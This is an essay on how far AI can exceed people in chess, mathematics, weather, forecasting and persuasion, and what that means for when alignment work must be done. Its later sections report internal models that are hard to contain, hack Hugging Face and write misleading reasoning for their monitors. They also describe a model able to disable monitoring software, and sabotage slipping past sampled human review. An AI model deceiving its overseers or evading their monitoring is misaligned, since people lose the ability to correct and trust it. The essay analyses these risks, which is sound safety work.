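Chess engines are certainly far ahead of people, but nobody can say by exactly how many rating points. Engines get their ratings by playing other engines, and people get theirs by playing other people. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which tests chess programs written by AI, explains that such groups use the same units but that a rating has a definite meaning only within the group that produced it.

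Engines are also still improving. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest, found that version 19 gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18, enough to score about 56% against it. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports 27,000 fast games between version 18 and other engines. Version 18 won 8,829, drew 16,773 and lost 1,398, or about 5%. A perfect player never loses from an equal position, so Stockfish 18 was still making mistakes at that speed, unless all its losses came from bad starting positions, which engine testers often use to get fewer draws.

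The number of draws in chess suggests that play can't get much better. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) gives draw rates of up to 65–75% among elite players and 95% among top engines. People sometimes agree to a draw to be safe, so their rate is partly a matter of choice. Correspondence chess is better evidence. Its players have days to think and may consult engines, and the best of them draw so often that Elo ratings stopped being informative. The game's international federation asked for a new rating system in 2021, which *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) describes. In the federation's games, draws become steadily more common as the players get stronger.

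Draws also limit how high a rating can go. Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play, and that an engine draws a fraction d of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. The perfect opponent scores 1 − d/2, so its Elo lead is

400 · log₁₀((2 − d) / d)

If an engine draws 70% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest, the perfect player's lead is about 108 Elo points. If the engine draws 95%, the lead is only 17 points, and no player, however intelligent, could do better against that engine. We don't know this draw rate for today's engines, because nobody has a perfect opponent to test them against. Matches between engines don't settle it, because two engines that draw 95% of their games with each other might both be overlooking the same winning moves.

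Go shows that a program can be far better than any person and still be far from perfect. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier, so there was much room above the best human play. Yet in 2023 a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 games out of 15 against a leading Go program, using a trick that researchers had found by training another program to look for weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones, and it didn't respond to the danger until too late.

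### Starting a rook down

A draw from the normal starting position in chess doesn't show how much better one player is than the other. Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, show more of the difference. Masters used to think an extra rook was easily enough to beat anyone.

*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), published by the project behind the open-source chess engine Leela, describes 31 games that Leela played in November 2025 without one of its rooks. Its human opponents had an average rating of 2,166. They each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and could earn prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer and played up to 12 games at once. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. According to Stockfish's analysis, every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, and some lost with more than 90%.

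In blitz games, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela started a rook down against grandmasters from the top 50 and won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. People do much better in longer games. Leela's operators estimate that, at the slower speed, an international master rated about 2,400 would score evenly against it with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600 would do so with an extra knight.

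The operators then tried a larger handicap, in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that they offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Challengers played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, winning by 20 points to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

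Leela wins these games by exploiting the way people play. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds chess, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and that the engine often has to make its position even worse to get a chance of winning. This would always fail against a perfect opponent. So although there is a limit to how well chess can be played, and engines may be near it when they play one another, their advantage over people can keep growing as they get better at causing mistakes.

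### Mathematics

Mathematics has no equivalent of a draw, because although Gödel showed that some statements are unprovable from any given axioms, nobody expects mathematicians to run out of provable ones. The best available measure of human ability is the list of problems that people have tried and failed to solve, and AI systems solved several of the most famous in 2026.

In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that if you place n points on a flat surface, no arrangement has many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a carefully scaled grid. Most experts agreed, so they usually tried to prove the conjecture rather than look for a better arrangement. The model found arrangements with many more such pairs by using ideas from algebraic number theory, a different part of mathematics.

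The Navier–Stokes problem took a much larger effort. The question is whether a smoothly flowing fluid that obeys the standard equations can develop a singularity, a point at which the flow becomes infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how OpenAI had roughly 10,000 AI agents work on it together. They exchanged almost five million messages and after 88 hours had proved that a singularity can occur. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

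The agents built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to build a singularity by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow. In their version, the outside force that stirs the fluid was too irregular to satisfy the official statement of the problem, and the agents found a way to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote that statement, calls the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

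On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from a simple estimate by much more than √n. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and that AI had proved a weaker version a few weeks before. He expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own terms. One of his readers linked to a claim that, months earlier, a person might have found a proof about a fiftieth as long.

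These results may depend on a narrow kind of ability, which would make them weaker evidence of headroom than they appear. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), which appeared before the last two proofs, divides AI's discoveries into counterexamples, which are hard to find but easy to check, and new uses for known techniques. On this view, an expert in algebraic number theory who had tried to beat Erdős's grid would probably have succeeded, but nobody with that background had a reason to try. AI systems avoid this problem because they know every field. They had not invented a substantial new theory when the essay appeared, but it predicts that they will, probably soon.

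Navier–Stokes fits this description fairly well, since the agents completed a method that two people had invented. The Riemann proof is harder to classify until someone understands it. If it contains a new theory, the view is already out of date. If it combines thousands of known results in a way no person could keep track of, the view is right but no longer implies much of a limit.

Ten thousand agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. No group of mathematicians has given one problem so much coordinated attention in so short a time. The result therefore shows what a large, fast collective can do, but it is weaker evidence that any one agent thinks better than a good mathematician.

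To judge how often AI succeeds, it helps to know how many problems it tried, not just which famous ones it solved. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had tried about 4,000, mostly after a single prompt. Its success rate was therefore about 9%, counting partial progress. That is remarkably high for problems that people had left open, though more than nine in ten attempts led to nothing that OpenAI published.

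First Proof, a group of mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that are not famous. Its *Third Batch* (2026) explains that researchers submit problems they have solved in at most 12 pages but not published, so no system can have seen the answers. About 30 experts grade the AI systems' proofs without knowing who or what wrote them. In October, First Proof (2026) reported that the best system, which combined several models, solved nine of the ten problems for a total of $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. The proofs were often poorly written, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers gave adequate credit to earlier work.

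The test can't measure how far AI has passed people, because a person has already solved every problem in it. But it shows that the successes of 2026 weren't confined to a few lucky cases.

### How far ahead anyone can see the weather

Weather forecasts have a limit because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the measurements keep growing. Suppose an error starts at size e and doubles every d days. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size E, it lasts for

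T = d · log₂(E / e) days

If errors double every d days, measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely extends the forecast by d · log₂ 10 days, or about 3.3d. With a doubling time of two days, that is about 6.6 more days. Under this formula, forecasts have no final limit, but each extra week requires measurements more than ten times as precise as the week before it did.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that, in the real atmosphere, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Errors in small features, such as a gust or a single cloud, double much faster than errors in a storm system. Better instruments remove the larger errors and leave smaller ones, which grow more quickly. If the first tenfold improvement added 6.6 days and each later one added half as much as the one before, any number of improvements would add less than 13.2 days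 in total.

Meteorologists have long put the limit of useful weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim's *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces this figure to a 1966 study, in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Later work mostly agreed. A 2019 study estimated that reducing today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other simulations reached 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

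Using a method that works backwards, Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network that predicts the weather six hours ahead and then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours.

1. They let GraphCast make a forecast from the best available record of the weather at some moment in 2020.
2. They compared the forecast with what the weather actually did.
3. They calculated how to adjust the starting conditions slightly so that the forecast would have been better.
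4. They repeated this many times, while gradually lengthening the forecast.

Over 732 starting times, the adjustments reduced the error in ten-day forecasts by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer tests, the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days, and better than chance for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather records. So better instruments might have measured the true starting conditions, and the atmosphere might be predictable for twice as long as people thought.

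Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, since finding the adjustments required knowing how the weather turned out. The adjustments might also cancel out faults in GraphCast instead of correcting faults in the record. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day.

In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each forecast. Changing about 90,000 numbers in the model reduced the ten-day error by about as much as changing the 10.8 million numbers that describe the starting weather. It is therefore unclear from GraphCast's success whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. The adjustments might even be overfitting,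 reproducing one particular month of weather without capturing anything true about the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days.

They also partly remedied the problem by accepting a change to the starting conditions only when it improved both models' forecasts. With this rule, Pangu-Weather's errors fell by 21% on average over ten days, compared with 14% without it. Some of the changes therefore probably do correct errors in the record.

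Today's weather forecasts are useful for about ten days. Even if the limit is 30 days, the best possible forecaster would see only three times as far ahead, and would need far better measurements to do it. A more intelligent system can improve the model and make better use of existing observations, but it can't work out the state of the air over the Pacific by reasoning alone.

### Predicting world events

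Narayanan and Kapoor gave forecasting world events, such as whether a government will fall by June, as an example of a task at which people are already close to the limit. The best human forecasters are superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Researchers often compare forecasters by Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

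In late 2025, superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, the main public comparison of human and AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put their lead over the best AI systems at 0.017, about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

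Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are good. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to revise them, although they do better in teams. An AI system may also just copy the market. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5 was given the market prices, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

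In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had seen. None of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten the price after allowing for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. This could mean that the market is already close to the best possible forecast, or that forecasters who can see the price tend to stay near it.

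The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer contest. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results for six seasons.

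| Season | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two results are too close to zero to show which team was better. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

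Even if AI forecasters are now level with people, two seasons are too few to tell whether they will stop there, because any system that improves past people is level with them at some point. Brier scores alone also don't show whether either group has reached a ceiling. Superforecasters scored about 0.085 on ForecastBench in 2025. That would be the best possible score if every event on the list really had a 9.4% chance of happening, since a perfect forecaster averages p(1 − p) on events with probability p. But if a better forecaster could have known most of the outcomes in advance, the best possible score would be much nearer to zero.

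Both people and machines could clearly get better at forecasting AI progress. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. OpenAI announced a proof of one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. One unlikely event proves little, but underestimating progress every year is a systematic error.

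Alexander also reports that AI systems are probably still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These questions matter most to people who use forecasts to make decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new predictions from superforecasters, which would remove one of Good Judgment's objections. If AI systems keep improving at other things but are still only level with the professionals after several more seasons, Narayanan and Kapoor will probably have been right about questions of this kind.

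### Changing people's minds

Their other example was persuasion. For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz in which more than 1,200 Americans took part. While some of them answered the questions, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus if they succeeded. People followed the AI's advice about 7.6 percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders' advice. The AI's advantage was clear but not huge, and the human persuaders were ordinary people, not professional negotiators or politicians.

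It is harder to persuade people about politics, because they already have opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a statement about it on a scale from 0 to 100. The most persuasive setup moved their ratings about 16 points on average, compared with a control group.

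Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in training compute added only about 1.6 points. At that rate, gaining another ten points would take about a millionfold increase. Training a model specifically to persuade worked better, raising its persuasiveness by up to 51%. Telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence raised it by up to 27%. Both methods made the models' claims less accurate.

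The effects were smaller when people were choosing between well-known candidates. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked to an AI system that supported one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. The system that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points.

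An average effect of 4, 10 or 16 points seems far from total control over people's opinions, and it suggests that the limit on persuasion depends largely on the listener. Someone who has heard every argument about Donald Trump may learn little from another. But these studies tested single conversations with strangers, using models that are now far out of date. Nobody has measured how much an AI could influence someone over a year as their trusted adviser. Even a small effect could decide a close election if an AI system talked to millions of voters at once.

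### What separates the cases

| Task | Best AI compared with people | What seems to set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chess from the normal start | Far better than anyone | Perfect play is probably a draw |
| Chess at odds | Beats most masters from a rook down | How often the opponent goes wrong |
| Research mathematics | Has solved problems that people couldn't | Nobody knows of a nearby limit |
| Weather | People need computers to compete at all | Chaos and imprecise measurements |
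| World events | About level with the best | Chance and missing information |
| Persuasion | Somewhat better than ordinary people | How willing the listener is to change |

The gap is widest in chess, Go and mathematics, where the rules or axioms contain everything a player or mathematician needs, so more thinking can always reveal more of what follows from them. Weather forecasters and political analysts depend on facts about the world that thinking alone can't supply. Once a forecaster has used the available facts well, a cleverer forecaster can add little until someone collects more facts.

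Practice might also explain some of the difference. Programs that play Go or prove theorems can find out almost immediately whether they succeeded, but a forecaster who predicts next year's elections has to wait until next year. AI might be close to human level in forecasting only because it has had fewer chances to learn, in which case the gap would widen with more practice. But weather forecasters get quick and plentiful feedback and still can't predict very far ahead, so practice can't be the whole explanation.

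The choice of tasks probably affects this comparison too. Chess became a famous test of machines partly because its results are easy to measure. We hear about the Riemann hypothesis because AI proved it, and much less about the thousands of problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve. Every task in the table also has a score that people more or less accept. Much ordinary work, such as running a school or deciding which research is worth doing, has no such score, and AI systems did badly on the METR tasks that called for similar judgement.

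## What the limits mean for when alignment work must be done

Alignment methods have to be ready before the systems that need them, so the schedule for alignment work depends more on how fast AI improves than on the limit it eventually reaches. A developer might postpone the work because they think AI will soon stop improving, or begin at once because they expect no such stop, but either decision would be based on the less important factor.

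### Three schedules

If AI levels off slightly above human level, researchers could study finished systems for years and correct the faults that showed up in ordinary use before anything much more capable appeared. Aviation became safe largely this way, as investigators studied each crash and engineers changed the next aircraft.

If the limit on intelligence is far above human level but progress is slow, developers get plenty of warning. Each generation of AI is only a little harder to check than the last, so developers can notice when a method begins to fail and still have time to replace it.

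If the limits on intelligence are far above human level and progress is fast, alignment methods have to work before anyone can test them on systems far more capable than humans. Developers can test the methods on weaker systems, but success there may not carry over, because testers will probably catch a weak system that tries to deceive them, while a system that can deceive them will pass their tests whether or not it is aligned.

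To see how much the speed matters, suppose AI needs a thousandfold increase in effective compute to get from systems whose work experts can check to systems whose work nobody can check. Suppose also that companies release a new generation every six months.

| Growth in effective compute | Time to grow a thousandfold | Generations to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year (better hardware alone) | 17 years | 34 |
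| Tenfold a year (the estimate of Genewein and colleagues) | 3 years | 6 |
| Ten times faster than that | Under 4 months | None |

The thousandfold figure is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on it much. As long as AI can get through the whole range, developers have the same amount of time whether the ceiling is just above the range or a billion times higher.

### Danger below the ceiling

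A limit on AI makes alignment less urgent only if it is below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. That level could be well short of superintelligence, because AI can be copied cheaply. Genewein and colleagues calculate that ten more years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For each copy of an AI system that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people alive. They call the resulting supply of cheap mental work "cognitive industrialization", and they expect some degree of it even if the best systems stop improving. If those copies had goals that nobody intended, they could be dangerous even if none were more capable than a human expert.

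Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI might gain a decisive advantage by being strongly superior in just one or two ways. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had much the same brains as the people they conquered. Smallpox and local allies also helped the conquistadors, which weakens the example, but it still shows that one group can conquer another without having a superior kind of mind.

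AI may already be approaching a dangerous level in one ability, hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how quickly models have learned to break into simulated company networks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to take over a small, weakly defended one. The institute then built harder networks, and two OpenAI models have now broken into the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted weakness.

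The institute spent five months building Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The new models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." At the median cost, a thousand such attacks would cost $168,000. If computing costs fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same attacks would cost about $10,000 two years later.

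The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Another evaluator, Irregular, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. So these results don't show that anyone with a subscription can now break into a well-run bank.

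The result still matters for alignment, because a model that can take over a company's network may also be able to disable the software its developer uses to monitor it. The institute's findings support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI uses that rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. A model could do either without far exceeding people at virtually everything.

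The public has not seen the most capable AI systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources say the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, though none is yet a superintelligence. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

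The sources are anonymous and the tests are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how serious the failures were. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

Some of the employees would rather keep future models inside the companies. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This seems right, since a company's own staff would give such a model access to code, computers and research. Mills adds that unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. If a model can do harm before its release, alignment work has to be finished before the company starts using it. OpenAI now has a rule of this kind, and GPT-6 Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation before employees could use it.

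### Why safety research could fall behind

Recursive self-improvement may not solve the problem of time, even though AI that speeds up AI research could speed up safety research as well. Ord expects it to accelerate the work that creates risks more than it accelerates technical safety research, discussion inside companies, or society's ability to understand and respond.

Even a modest difference between how much AI speeds up capabilities research and how much it speeds up alignment research could matter. Suppose dangerous systems are ten years away at the present pace, and the alignment work they require will take eight. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the alignment work takes about ten months and still finishes before the dangerous systems arrive at twelve. If capabilities research becomes ten times faster but alignment research only five times faster, the alignment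 work takes about 19 months and finishes seven months too late. Laws and public debate would hardly speed up.

Ord also warns that a misaligned AI helping to build its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them, so a single failure might be permanent. He adds that a company's lead of a few months over its rivals would mean a much larger gap in capability than it does now, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. None of this requires unlimited growth, since even a constant tenfold speed-up of research would bring many of the same dangers.

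A plateau could give safety researchers time to catch up. If AI stopped improving for ten years at a level where it was useful but not dangerous, researchers could repeat their experiments, observe how systems behave over long periods, and use AI to help. Legislators would have time to pass laws and see whether they worked.

However, a natural plateau might come too late to help. In the scenario Ord finds plausible, progress levels off only after a period of very rapid growth, and by then AI may already be far above the dangerous level. People could instead impose a plateau at a level they choose. Ord lists possible restrictions on self-improvement, including limits on how much capability may increase each month and compulsory pauses at particular levels. He also suggests requiring companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, which would give governments some warning if the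 rounds were getting shorter.

### Checking work that people can't do

Many plans for aligning superintelligence rely on AI to do most of the research. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, discusses this in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). He expects better graders, and fixes for the ways models cheat them, to help with the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, so the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

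Somebody would then have to judge whether the solution was good. No automatic test exists for whether an AI will stay honest once it has the power to do as it likes. The halting problem also implies that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever take a particular harmful action. Engineers could still prove that a specific system never will, if they had designed it to make the proof possible. Nobody knows how to do this for large neural networks, whose makers can't fully explain how they work.

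People can also check only a limited amount of AI's work. If 10,000 artificial researchers each write one report a day, and a company has 100 experts who can each examine two a day, the experts will see 2% of the reports. If ten of a day's reports contain sabotage and the experts choose at random, they have only an 18% chance of examining any of the ten, and they might not recognise the sabotage. AI could check the rest, but then the company would have to know that the AI checkers were trustworthy too.

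The danger is greatest when AI is better at deceiving people than people are at detecting the deception. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current methods would then stop working.

Another part of the work depends on people even if AI is honest. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks deciding what we want AI to do will be the last task left to humans, according to 张's Chinese news report *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Companies already need large teams for this, because people have to decide how a model should behave in a huge number of situations. More capable AI can explain the options, but it can't make people agree more quickly.

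Limits on human judgement could hold back alignment even if AI itself had no limit near human level. They would hold back capability much less, at least on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where AI can learn from automatic tests. If AI did have a limit near human level, alignment would be easier and less urgent, because experts could still check AI's work.

### The case for starting later

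The main reason to wait is that early work may be aimed at the wrong kind of system. For example, work on the ideal reasoners MIRI once imagined would have been of little use for today's language models. More recently, developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. But Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models show less of their reasoning and sometimes write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. This method seemed promising a year or two ago, but it may already be losing its value.

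It could happen again. In the same Chinese report, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, suggests that further progress might require a fundamentally new technology, which today's AI may not be able to invent. Progress could then stop for years, and alignment methods designed for language models might not work on whatever came next.

Progress might also be fast without producing systems very unlike today's. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that models will become superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, and that this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". If that is right, developers can continue to release systems, see what goes wrong and fix it. Money spent on theories of superintelligence might do more good if spent on repairing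 insecure software or preparing hospitals for an epidemic. Such resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues favour, also protects people from AI whose makers never tried to align it.

These are good reasons to choose early work carefully, but some work would be useful for almost any kind of AI, such as improving security at AI companies, setting up independent testing and training researchers. Christiano argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

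### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show which beliefs matter most to the choice between starting and waiting. Suppose that:

- there is a 50% chance that AI will level off before it becomes dangerous, and a 50% chance that the ceiling is much higher;
- if the ceiling is higher, dangerous systems will arrive in 5 years (25% likely), 12 years (25%) or 30 years (50%);
- the alignment work will take ten years;
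- researchers can start now or wait five years, by which time they will know whether AI has levelled off.

If they start now, they finish in year 10 and are late only if dangerous systems arrive in year 5. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5%. If they wait, they finish in year 15 and are also late if the systems arrive in year 12, so the chance of being late doubles to 25%.

If AI levels off, researchers who waited will have avoided five years of unnecessary work. There is a 50% chance of this, so waiting saves an expected 2.5 years of work, but it also raises the chance of being late by 12.5 percentage points. Starting now is the better choice if being late would be worse than wasting 20 years of research (2.5 divided by 0.125), and losing control of AI would be far worse than that.

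Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Assumption changed | Late if they start now | Late if they wait | Extra risk from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5 points |
| The higher ceiling is only 10% likely | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5 points |
| The middle date is year 20, not year 12 | 12.5% | 12.5% | None |
| The work takes 15 years | 25% | 25% | None |
| Waiting shortens the work to 6 years | 12.5% | 12.5% | None |

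Even if the higher ceiling is only 10% likely, starting now is still better if being late would be worse than wasting 180 years of research. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will level off safely could therefore still want to start. Moving one arrival date by eight years has a larger effect, because it removes the advantage of starting now completely. In general, the extra risk is

p × [F(W + d) − F(W)]

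where p is the probability of the higher ceiling, W is the years of work needed, d is the delay, and F(t) is the chance that dangerous systems arrive within t years if the ceiling is higher. The expression in brackets is the chance that they arrive after an early start would have finished but before a late start does. The arrival date, compared with the time the work takes, therefore drives the answer. The height of the ceiling matters only through p, which depends on whether it is above or below the dangerous level.

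The last row of the table is the best argument for waiting. If researchers could learn enough during a five-year wait to do ten years' work in six, they would lose nothing by waiting. They might learn that much if AI changes a great deal in the meantime and then helps with the research. But researchers learn much of what they know about a method's faults by trying it, which they would not do while waiting.

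Treating the work as either finished or useless also exaggerates the difference between the two plans. Half-finished work might prevent some accidents, so starting now could help even if dangerous systems arrived in year 5.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Much depends on the arrival date, but forecasters disagree about it by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May. It asked about AI that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier.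 Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Many people who follow AI closely expect it much sooner. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a discussion between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident of that, while Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated soon, perhaps in 2027, and to accelerate greatly afterwards.

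Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if this century |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if this century |
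| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| Schulman | AI surpasses top experts at all computer-based mental work | In three to four years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI exceeds every human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |

The forecasts are for different events, so some of the gaps between the dates may not be real disagreements. But Christiano's event is more extreme than the expert panel's, and he still gives it a one-in-three chance within a year. The panel's experts also disagree widely with each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted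 for the rest.

The panel has probably been too cautious. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and OpenAI's models solved one in 2026. In the spring of 2026, the experts predicted that the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. On the other hand, most predictions by people who expect superintelligence very soon can't be checked yet. These people also tend to think about AI all day, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many of them revised their dates at the same time, after METR's report in November.

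Even the panel's dates are a reason to start alignment work soon. Its forecasts imply about a 20% chance that the kind of AI it was asked about will arrive between 2039 and 2050, or nearly two percentage points a year. If such AI were dangerous without alignment, finishing the work in 2045 instead of 2040 would add about nine percentage points of risk.

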